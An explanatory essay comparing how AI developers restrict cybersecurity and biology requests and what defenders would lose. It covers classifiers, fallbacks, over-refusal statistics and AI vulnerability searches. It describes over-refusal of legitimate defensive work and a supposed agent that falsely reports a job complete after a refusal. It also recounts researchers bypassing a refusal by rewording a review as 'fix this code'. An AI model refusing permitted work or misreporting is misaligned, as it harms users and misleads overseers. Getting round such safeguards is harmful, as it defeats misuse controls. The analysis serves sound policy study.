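# What cyber defenders would lose if AI help with hacking were restricted as tightly as AI help with biology

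## How AI developers restrict biology and cybersecurity requests

AI developers limit what their strongest models will do in a few fields where a good answer could help someone cause large-scale harm. Two of these fields are biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model that can help design a medicine may also be able to help design a weapon. Developers restrict the two fields differently. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its best public model in June 2026, it blocked almost every biology question but allowed a good deal of security work.

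That difference matters to cyber defenders, who now use AI models to find and repair software flaws, study attacks and train staff. They would lose some of that help if developers restricted security requests as tightly as biology requests. How much they would lose is a separate question from how many attacks the restriction would prevent.

### The life of a software flaw

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to write logs, which are records of what the programs do. In 2021 it had a serious vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. When Log4j logged text in a particular format, it would fetch and run code from an outside computer named in the text. Anyone who could get such text into a log, for instance by typing it into a chat window, could take over the machine. The text is an example of an exploit, which is code or steps that make use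 of a vulnerability. Attackers write exploits to break in, but defenders also write them to prove that a flaw is real.

In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported the flaw to Log4j's maintainers. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide what changes enter an open-source project, one whose code anyone can read and reuse. In December Log4j's maintainers released a patch, a change meant to remove the vulnerability, and then more patches because the first was incomplete. The flaw was listed as CVE-2021-44228 in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known vulnerabilities, and nicknamed Log4Shell. Defenders and attackers could now both look it up, so every organisation with Log4j somewhere in its systems had to find the software and patch it before attackers exploited the flaw.

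AI models can now do much of this work. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to a model named Claude Mythos Preview. The Hacker News reported that the model wrote, without human help, a working exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system (CVE-2026-4747). A request for such an exploit is dual-use, meaning that the answer would help an attacker as much as a defender, such as FreeBSD's maintainers. The wording of the request often doesn't show which of them is asking.

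### Classifiers, safety margins and fallbacks

Anthropic restricts biology and cybersecurity requests mainly with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model and check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write rules for which topics to allow and which to restrict, use the rules to prepare training examples, and train the classifier on those examples. Once in service, the classifier checks each request and everything else the model reads while answering, including files, web search results and stored memory. Anthropic warns users that text they never typed can therefore trigger a block.

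No classifier sorts perfectly, so the developer has to choose which mistakes it prefers. A boundary drawn right at the edge of the dangerous requests will let a few of them through. Anthropic draws it further out, so that the classifier also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin. Under this approach, a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get past (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A wider margin produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks, but it offers some protection against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that trick the safeguards. A jailbreak that gets a user only slightly past the boundary gives access only to requests that are probably harmless.

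When the classifier flags a request in one of the Claude apps, the system reruns the request on a fallback model, a less capable one from Anthropic's Opus series, instead of simply refusing. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. According to Anthropic, the conversation then stays on Opus. The user can switch back, but the original request remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Programmers who build their own software on the model have to configure the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

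Falling back to Opus makes a block less restrictive, but it helps less with security work than one might expect. By default, Anthropic has Opus and the smaller Sonnet models block the more dangerous kinds of dual-use security request, including exploitation, so the second model may also refuse a defender who asks for an exploit.

### Biology on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, it began blocking far more biology requests than the narrow set of questions about biological weapons it had blocked until then. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day to a small vetted group, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic gave two reasons for the wider restrictions. It was worried that well-resourced groups might want help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the models had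 to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated virus, a small virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. They beat specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Someone with bad intentions could apply the same skill to a dangerous virus.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, including many that were almost certainly harmless. It expected this to frustrate people, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, even for users with no interest in biology.

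Anthropic loosened its biology classifier on 7 August. It rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and it could give clinicians more support. But Anthropic still blocked everything it considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The drop in fallbacks therefore came from narrowing the safety margin, which mostly helped patients and students and did almost nothing for working virologists.

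### Cybersecurity on the same model

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts security tasks into four categories, each treated differently. The company never aimed to block security work as a whole.

| Category | Example tasks | Treatment on Fable 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware or other malware (hostile software); sabotaging power or water systems; evading antivirus tools; carrying off stolen data | Block everything |
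| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; moving from machine to machine inside a network; assessing industrial control systems; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block everything, until better controls on who has access exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as safety margin |
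| Benign | Secure coding; fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities; log analysis; incident response; taking malware apart to see how it works; courses and certifications | Allow, apart from false positives |

Penetration testing means attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points before a criminal does. Incident response means understanding and stopping an intrusion and repairing the damage.

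A task falls in the prohibited category if it helps attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders also regularly practise some of these tasks, such as evading detection tools. The high-risk category is harder to justify by the task alone, because security professionals do this work every day. A penetration test differs from a break-in in who does it and with whose authority, which a classifier has difficulty judging from text alone.

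Finding vulnerabilities can fall in either dual-use category. It is low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaw and high-risk if only Fable could, so the line moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this principle with Log4Shell in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming, as the example does, that nothing else could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

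The classifier blocks all requests in biology's single dual-use category. Cybersecurity has two dual-use categories, and Anthropic intends to allow part of the second because it believes that finding and reporting flaws helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

For a time, the classifier was much stricter in practice than the table indicates. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both new models after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had the model identify several vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its tests then showed that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.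 Anthropic described what the researchers had unlocked as routine defensive work, but it still trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and it brought Fable 5 back on 1 July. The company acknowledged that the new classifier produced more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging.

### How often the safeguards fire

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They were probably a small nuisance for most users, but that average is a poor guide to what a security team experienced, for several reasons.

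The main limitation is that the average covers all users. If one session in fifty were security work and the classifier interrupted all of them, those sessions would add only two percentage points to the average, which could still be under 5%. One in fifty is a hypothetical share, and Anthropic's launch figures don't include the real one. The average also counts interrupted sessions rather than individual blocks, so a session with ten blocks counts the same as a session with one. It was also measured before the stricter classifier of 1 July.

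The Hacker News pointed out that the figure counts every fallback, including justified ones, so it is an upper limit on total disruption and doesn't show how much of that disruption was mistaken. It also includes fallbacks over biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model.

Security professionals at the time described a problem much worse than the 5% figure suggests. According to SC Media, security veteran Matt Suiche said that even asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. This is an anecdote, and people who are blocked complain more than people who aren't. But secure coding is in the benign category, so such complaints suggest that the margin extended well into work that Anthropic wanted to allow.

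### Changes up to November 2026

The largest change to the cyber rules came with Fable 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates to 1 September. Users could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and binary-based vulnerability scanning (searching a finished program for flaws without its source code) still went to Opus, as did life-science research and development. Commercial pressure contributed to the loosening. Axios quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, whose customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

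Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. It is again the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2, with what Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The figure most often cited for it is 55% fewer blocked requests. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), that figure covers blocks in general and compares Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, not with the much stricter Fable 5. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early tests on the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork, a tool for office work. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. Penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research remain blocked.

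If cyber and biology blocks made up nearly all blocks on Fable 5.1, a 60% fall in cyber blocks and a 40% fall in biology blocks would average out to 55% only if about three quarters of the blocks were for cybersecurity. The percentages are rounded, so the true share could be quite different. Still, the cyber safeguards appear to have interrupted more requests than the biology ones, even though the cyber rule was looser. This would make sense if far more people use these tools to write software than to do biology, and it means that a biology-style rule for security would affect much more work than the biology rule does.

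OpenAI and Google also restrict both fields. OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework. It first applied its "High" capability safeguards for biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. It opened a trusted-access scheme for security professionals at the same time as the cybersecurity safeguards. It has since built a model specifically for security work, which Anthropic lists as "GPT-6 Cyber" among the competitors in its own benchmark table. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds in both fields and calls for extra safeguards when a model reaches one. Fable is the natural model for judging what "as tight as biology" would mean, because Anthropic's published categories let readers compare the two fields task by task on a single model.

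### Three readings of "as tight as biology"

The biology rules changed so much between June and the autumn that "as tightly as AI help with biology" can mean at least three things, and how much defenders would lose depends heavily on the meaning.

- Reading A: the developer blocks nearly the whole topic. This was biology on Fable 5 at launch. Applied to security, it would take away all four categories, down to reading logs, repairing a known flaw and studying for a certificate.
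- Reading B: the developer blocks all dual-use work and allows routine work. This has been biology for the general public since August. Applied to security, it would block both dual-use categories in full, including every search for new vulnerabilities, and leave the benign category open, less whatever the safety margin catches.
- Reading C: the developer applies reading B to the public but gives verified professionals looser safeguards. Biology is now moving to this arrangement, with a verification programme for life scientists that enrolled its first participants around September.

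Existing cyber safeguards already impose much of what reading B would. In July, Fable 5 was close to it, since the classifier blocked the high-risk category outright and a large fraction of the low-risk one. Since September, the rules for finding vulnerabilities in source code have been clearly looser than reading B, but unverified Fable users still face roughly its restrictions on exploits, penetration testing and scanning finished programs.

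The arrangement in Reading C also partly exists. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered security professionals three tiers of access since 6 October. Nobody needs the program for everyday secure development, but a verified penetration tester already works under roughly the terms that C describes.

Defenders who lack verification and need an exploit to prove a flaw already bear part of this loss, and their experience is evidence about the rest. Under the full reading B, defenders would mainly also lose help with finding vulnerabilities in source code and with milder dual-use tasks, such as scanning public systems. Only reading A would restrict help with patching, incident response, malware analysis and teaching by design, though under reading B the safety margin could still catch some of that work by mistake, as it did in June and July.

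## The argument from lost defence, and what counts as a loss

In June 2026, while US export controls kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories argued that the controls hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). A day later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories.

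Katie Moussouris, who had read the research behind the controls, explained the reasoning in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known or planted flaws for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris argues that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes this way every day, and that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing bugs.

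The letter was about a complete shutdown, but the same reasoning applies to a biology-style restriction, which blocks all dual-use requests in a field plus a margin of harmless ones. It has five premises:

1. Defenders do much of their work with AI, and much of that work needs dual-use help.
2. A biology-style restriction would block that help.
3. What defenders could use instead is worse.
4. The blocked work would have prevented real harm.
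5. Biology has no defensive demand of similar size and urgency.

If all five premises hold, equally strict limits on AI help cause a greater loss of defence in cybersecurity than in biology. Premises 1 to 4 are enough to show that defenders lose something, and premise 5 is needed only for the comparison. If defensive demand turned out to be just as high in biology, security teams would lose no less, and the biology rule would cause a greater loss than it appears to.

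### What would support or sink each premise

Defenders' requests are evidence of whether they need dual-use help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", 11.2% of the others and 12.2% overall. Those rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty contained such words. That low share is only weak evidence against premise 1, because a request can be dual-use without sounding like an attack. Request logs from working security teams, sorted by whether each answer would also help an attacker, would be better evidence. If nearly all the requests were for help with reading logs and applying known patches, the premise would fail.

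Premise 2 is partly true by definition, since a block on dual-use requests blocks dual-use requests, but it is unclear how much other work it would also block. In the competition data, models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points in a machine's settings) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about log analysis. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which users said they were defenders, such as "I'm on the blue team", and only 13.7% of the same prompts with that statement removed. The models date from 2024 and had learned to refuse in training, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a separate classifier would behave in 2026. They do suggest that safeguards block defensive work most often when it looks like attack. The premise would fail if defenders could get the same result through requests that are still allowed, as the researchers did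 when they asked for a fix instead of a review. Anthropic blocked that workaround with its July classifier.

Premise 3 is hard for the letter's signatories to defend, because they also argued that other leading models behave the same way. Anthropic's own tests confirmed this, even on its small model Haiku 4.5, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. That makes the controls look pointless against attackers, but defenders who lost Fable 5 could also have done this particular work with another model.

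The case for premise 3 is stronger on harder tasks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a US government test of exploit writing on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7, Opus 4.8 38.1 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 21.4. But such gaps can close quickly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an April evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos.

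Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts premise 3 into mathematical form. Under a restriction, each defender waits a random time for an adequate substitute, with a constant rate λ_D per year, so the share still without one after t years is e^(−λ_D·t). At λ_D = 0.7, a value Commey chose for illustration, half of the defenders are still waiting after one year. Sophisticated attackers have their own rate, λ_S, and the restriction gives them an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is larger than λ_D. Moussouris believes it is, and argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos while attackers carry on with foreign and open-weight models. But defenders can download open-weight models too, so Moussouris would need to explain why they would be slower to use them, such as company rules or a lack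 of hardware and skilled staff. Measured waiting times for both groups would settle the matter, but Commey's rates are assumptions.

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it concerns attacks that never happened. As Mosk points out, finding a vulnerability is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Mosk compared 13 large US organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from its models. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 1.4%, mainly because attackers were already using fewer of them when they became public.

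Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. That may be right, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, and the share would also have fallen if attackers would never have used the extra flaws. A fall in the number would be much stronger evidence, as would cases in which attackers independently discovered a flaw soon after defenders had repaired it. If AI-found flaws went unrepaired for years and no attackers tried to exploit them, premise 4 would be doubtful.

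On premise 5, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* against applying conclusions about software to other fields. Publishing a software vulnerability often favours defence, but the balance elsewhere depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence exists. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, estimated from Anthropic's usage data that checking every pathogen-related request would affect only 0.85% of queries. A small number of requests can still be urgent. Anthropic notes that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and blocking a few vaccine laboratories during an outbreak could do more harm than blocking thousands of programmers. Evidence of such harm would refute the premise.

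### Defining the forgone defensive benefit

The loss in this argument is the forgone defensive benefit, meaning the additional harm defenders would have prevented if the help had not been blocked. For a given group of defenders, period and restriction, it equals P₁ − P₀, where P₁ is the harm they would be expected to prevent without the restriction and P₀ is the harm they would be expected to prevent under it. Attackers' access to AI is held the same in both cases. P₀ includes the harm defenders still prevent by hand, with older tools, with a weaker model or through verified access.

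The loss from a restriction is smaller than the total value of AI in security. A model that reads a million log files may be very valuable, but none of that value is lost if the restriction still allows log analysis. Mosk's estimates are closer to the right comparison than a count of everything AI finds, because the Chinese firms had their own AI tools.

Inconvenience doesn't count by itself either. Moussouris mocks a biology filter that reacted to a question about bee flatulence, which was probably irritating but didn't let an attacker in. An hour that an analyst spends rewording a prompt counts as a loss only if the delay causes harm. The distinction is less clear for automated agents. Campbell and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that an agent that meets a refusal may fail silently and report the job complete while the system stays exposed.

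The forgone benefit also differs from the net effect of a restriction, which includes the attacks it prevents. In Commey's model, a planner compares two sides at a chosen date:

φ_D·ΔC_D against φ_S·ΔC_S + φ_O·ΔC_O + I

Each ΔC is the expected capability that a group would gain if the developer released the model. The groups are defenders (D), sophisticated attackers (S) and opportunists (O), who have few other ways to get that capability. Each φ converts capability into harm prevented or caused, and I is the harm from not being able to recall a released model. The left-hand side corresponds to the defensive benefit lost under a restriction. Even if that benefit is large, the restriction can be worth having if the right-hand side is larger.

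Studies of AI-enabled attacks often make the opposite simplification and leave out the benefit to defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets that benefit to zero when estimating harm, so it describes its estimate as an upper bound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### The formula

For vulnerability finding, the definition becomes a product of six factors:

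loss = valid findings × share blocked × share not recovered by substitutes × share that would have been fixed in time × chance of exploitation otherwise × harm per exploitation

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid findings | Real, new flaws that defenders would find with AI help in the period, after triage has removed false positives |
| Share blocked | The part of those findings that depends on requests the restriction blocks |
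| Share not recovered by substitutes | The part of the blocked findings that defenders fail to make some other way |
| Share that would have been fixed in time | The part of the remainder for which someone would have written a patch, and users installed it, before an attack |
| Chance of exploitation otherwise | The probability that attackers would have found and used the flaw if nobody had fixed it |
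| Harm per exploitation | The damage to all the victims whom the fix would have protected |

Four of the factors are fractions between zero and one, so their product can't be larger than the smallest of them. Suppose defenders would make 10,000 valid findings, the restriction blocks all of them, no substitute recovers any, and users would have installed every patch in time. If attackers would have used only one flaw in 10,000, the restriction causes only one extra exploitation. The number is also small if the chance of exploitation is high but substitutes recover nearly all the findings. With a fraction that small, the total loss could be large only if each exploitation did enormous harm, on the scale of Log4Shell.

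Multiplying six averages can also mislead, because the factors are related. Weaker models recover the easier findings, so defenders lose the difficult ones. If attackers have only the same weaker models, they probably won't find the difficult flaws either, and the chance of exploitation for the lost findings is below average. But if attackers have better tools than the restricted defenders, the lost findings may be exactly the ones attackers exploit. Each factor therefore has to be an average over the findings that remain after the earlier factors, not over all vulnerabilities.

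Incident response needs a different version of the calculation because the attack has already begun. This version starts with the number of intrusions instead of findings and leaves out the chance of exploitation. "Fixed in time" becomes the share of cases in which the blocked help would have let responders contain the intrusion sooner. The last factor is the damage that earlier containment would have avoided.

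Training is further removed from any particular attack. To estimate the loss, one would multiply the number of learners by the share whose lessons the restriction blocks, the share who can't learn the same thing from a course or a book, and the share who go on to defensive work. The last factor is the extra harm each of them would prevent over a career because of that lesson. This is almost impossible to measure, so any estimate for training will be much less certain than one for vulnerabilities.

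### Three hard cases

If a model finds a flaw in abandoned software and nobody ever fixes it, defenders would lose nothing if that find were blocked, because the share fixed in time is zero. An administrator who switches off the vulnerable feature counts as having fixed the flaw on that machine. Finding a flaw without fixing it can even do damage. Mosk cites earlier research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. The formula can't go below zero, but P₁ − P₀ can be negative, and in such a case the block would have helped defenders.

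Suppose a defender would find a bug a month later without AI help than with it. Finding it then would still prevent later harm, so the loss from the restriction is the risk during the extra month. If attackers were equally likely to start using the bug at any time over two years, that month would account for one twenty-fourth of the total risk. The fraction would be much higher if attackers had just obtained a model that could find the same bug.

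The last case is a proof-of-concept exploit, written only to confirm that a flaw is real. It protects people indirectly, because a maintainer who has seen it may fix a flaw that would otherwise have been left among many doubtful reports. The loss is therefore the number of additional flaws that people would have fixed in time because of the exploit. That number depends on the type of flaw. A crash or an automatic memory checker can confirm many memory errors, but Mosk explains that no automatic test can confirm a missing permission check, so a demonstration should be worth more for that type of flaw. A test that a patch works often also shows how to attack the unpatched version, so a ban on exploits can also block some of the repair work.

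### Weighing each request instead of banning the topic

The formula estimates the loss from a whole policy, but a developer also needs a rule for individual requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says AI companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, but the cyber thresholds it lists for its members all describe what an attacker could do.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a way to consider defensive benefit as well as offensive risk. The framework, which the AI security company Irregular published in February, has five parameters. Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by answering, and offensive risk is how much harm that attack could do. Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the user's protection, and expected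 frequency is how often legitimate users make such a request. Technical complexity is the level of skill in the answer, which affects both attack and defence because a simple answer adds little to what a web search would provide.

One example starts with a request to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, which contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning the same code for common security flaws contributes a little. Also asking the model to write an exploit for those flaws contributes meaningfully, and asking it to find targets on the internet and run the exploit automates nearly the whole attack. A biology-style restriction would treat the last three requests alike. Under Irregular's approach, a developer could allow the security scan, block the automated attack and decide whether to allow the exploit request based on how much risk it accepts.

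The framework can also produce strict rules. One sample policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse a request to review and harden a company's settings for DNS, the internet's address directory, because experts rated the risk as medium, even though they rated the benefit as significant. Linder and colleagues think this policy would certainly be too restrictive.

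The experts ignored the user's stated purpose when they rated requests, because it can change a model's response even when the requested actions are identical. Three leading models had been asked to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and delete the logs. They refused when the request opened with a malicious purpose and complied when it didn't.

Restricting by topic has an advantage over this approach when an attacker splits an operation into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, which rates prompts one at a time, may miss such attacks. Wybitul argues that refusing borderline requests by default makes the splitting much harder. This matters more where a single missed attack could be catastrophic, so the case for blocking a whole topic is stronger there.

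The framework also doesn't measure the benefit defenders would lose under restrictions. Multiplying defensive benefit by expected frequency would give something closer to the gross value of the model's answers than to the loss from restricting them. Technical complexity is a rough proxy for whether defenders could manage without the model, and none of the five parameters covers whether anyone installs the resulting patch. The ratings are expert judgements in broad categories, and the experts sometimes disagreed.

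## Finding vulnerabilities in open-source code

The formula for the forgone defensive benefit starts with the number of valid findings, and most of the public evidence on that number comes from searches of open-source code. The argument that restrictions would weaken defence is also strongest here, because one flaw can expose a huge number of people and hardly anyone is paid to look for it.

Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, says curl is on more than 30 billion devices, mostly because other products contain its library, libcurl. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Daniel Stenberg (2025), curl's founder and lead developer, wrote that curl's security team had seven members in 2025 and was receiving three or four security reports a week, most of which didn't identify a real security problem. Checking a report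 could take from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

Curl has now had five external audits, and few other programs have received as much scrutiny, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). Volunteers or nonprofit foundations maintain many other widely used projects, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* notes that these maintainers may lack the money or staff to defend them thoroughly. Thousands of companies may rely on the same library, but each has little reason to pay for a review that benefits all the others. Attackers can also read the code, and they don't have to report the vulnerabilities they find.

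### How an AI search works

A program called a harness coordinates the search by giving the model tools, dividing up the work and collecting the results. The harness described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) helps the model map the code, starts more copies of the model to scan it, sorts their findings and writes reports.

Mapping means working out what each part of the program does, especially which parts handle data from strangers, such as incoming messages or uploaded files. The search concentrates on those parts because they could give an attacker a way in. The model then reads the code for possible flaws, such as a function that copies a message into a fixed space in memory without first checking that the message fits.

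Most suspected vulnerabilities take little effort to identify and many aren't real, so the model tests them by running the program on inputs that should trigger the fault. A memory error usually shows up as a crash or an alarm from an automatic checker. For a missing permission check, the model has to show that it accessed something without authorization.

When a test succeeds, the model can build a proof, an input or script that triggers the flaw every time. It may also combine several flaws into a working attack. It then removes duplicates, because two crashes in different places can come from the same mistake. It also judges each flaw's severity by how much access an attacker would need, how common the vulnerable set-up is and how much damage could follow.

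For findings that go through Anthropic's full process, people at a security firm or at Anthropic then repeat much of this work. They reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers.

The table shows which steps a biology-style restriction would block under reading A (nearly the whole topic) and reading B (all dual-use work). Anthropic's July 2026 categories cover whole tasks rather than single steps, so the last column is an inference from them.

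| Step | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Map the code | Block if the purpose is security | Allow, as ordinary programming help |
| Form suspicions | Block | Block, as a search for new vulnerabilities |
| Run tests | Block | Block tests that hunt for flaws; allow ordinary software tests |
| Build a proof | Block | Block, as exploit development |
| Remove duplicates | Block | Allow for flaws that people already know about |
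| Judge severity | Block | Allow in part; block working out how far an attacker could get |

Reading B would still allow a few steps, but they are of little use alone. Defenders need a suspected vulnerability before they have anything to test, prove or rate, so blocking the step that identifies one ends the search.

Under Fable 5.2's looser rules, unverified users mainly lose a working exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real, which can be a serious loss. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, as saying that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done", since an engineer can verify it immediately.

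Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and protects website traffic, saw the same gap when it ran other leading models in the harness it had used for Claude Mythos Preview. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs, but they tended to stop after describing a bug, without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs, of the kind engineers would normally have left in a backlog, into one serious exploit.

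### What Project Glasswing found

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The partners search their own software and mostly keep the results private. Anthropic searches open-source projects and publishes running totals.

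By 22 May, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had produced 23,019 candidates, which were unverified crashes or suspected flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Of these, they confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as valid and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical, which means the model had overrated nearly a third of the valid flaws.

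Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and estimated nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This assumes that the unchecked findings are about as good as the checked ones. Anthropic didn't explain how the firms chose the 1,752, and if they began with the most convincing reports, the rest would be worse. The rates also can't be applied to the other 16,817 candidates, which the model had rated medium or low.

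Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 candidates by 2 November, this time from Mythos Preview and other Claude models together. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 as valid (94.2%). "Valid" here includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code isn't normally reachable. Only new flaws belong in the formula, so some of the 6,009 should be excluded.

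Maintainers had received 5,087 findings in 680 projects. Outside firms had checked 1,862 of these first. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for raw reports. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the findings.

Anthropic acknowledges that human review is the slow step. If people can check about 6,000 findings while the model produces 38,000, most of the rest would sit in a queue, so defenders would lose much less from a block on the search than if all 38,000 could be checked. The queued findings would become more valuable if reviewers, or better models, could work through them faster.

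Glasswing also took place under a restriction, since its findings came only from Anthropic's own scans and from vetted partners. It gives a good idea of what a strong model can find, but much of that would still be found under a biology-style rule that blocked public requests and left Anthropic free to scan and to vet partners. Such a rule would stop everyone else's searches, which nobody has counted.

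### Firefox and Cloudflare

According to Anthropic, within the first month most partners had each found hundreds of high or critical vulnerabilities in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false positive rate lower than that of human testers.

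Mozilla engineers fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148 of the Firefox browser after scanning it with Claude Opus 4.6. They fixed 271 in Firefox 150 after using an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

Only part of the twelvefold rise can be attributed to the newer model. The Firefox team had been working on these searches around the clock since February and had probably become better at running them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models with part of the overall effort. The 271 are still better evidence of quality than any count of candidates, because the engineers responsible for the code decided that each one needed a fix.

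Firefox and Cloudflare both have paid security engineers who know the code. A two-person volunteer project using the same model would find flaws too, but it might not be able to tell which ones are serious.

### A forged certificate in wolfSSL

wolfSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections. Billions of devices use it, according to Anthropic, and it has a reputation for being secure. Among other things, it checks certificates, the digital documents that prove that a website is the one it claims to be. A trusted authority signs each certificate, and the device should accept only a certificate with a correct signature.

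wolfSSL checks a certificate's signature against a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the certificate's contents, rather than against the full certificate. A digest that is too short doesn't reliably identify one certificate, so rules set a minimum size. According to *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, wolfSSL failed to enforce those rules for ECDSA, a common type of signature.

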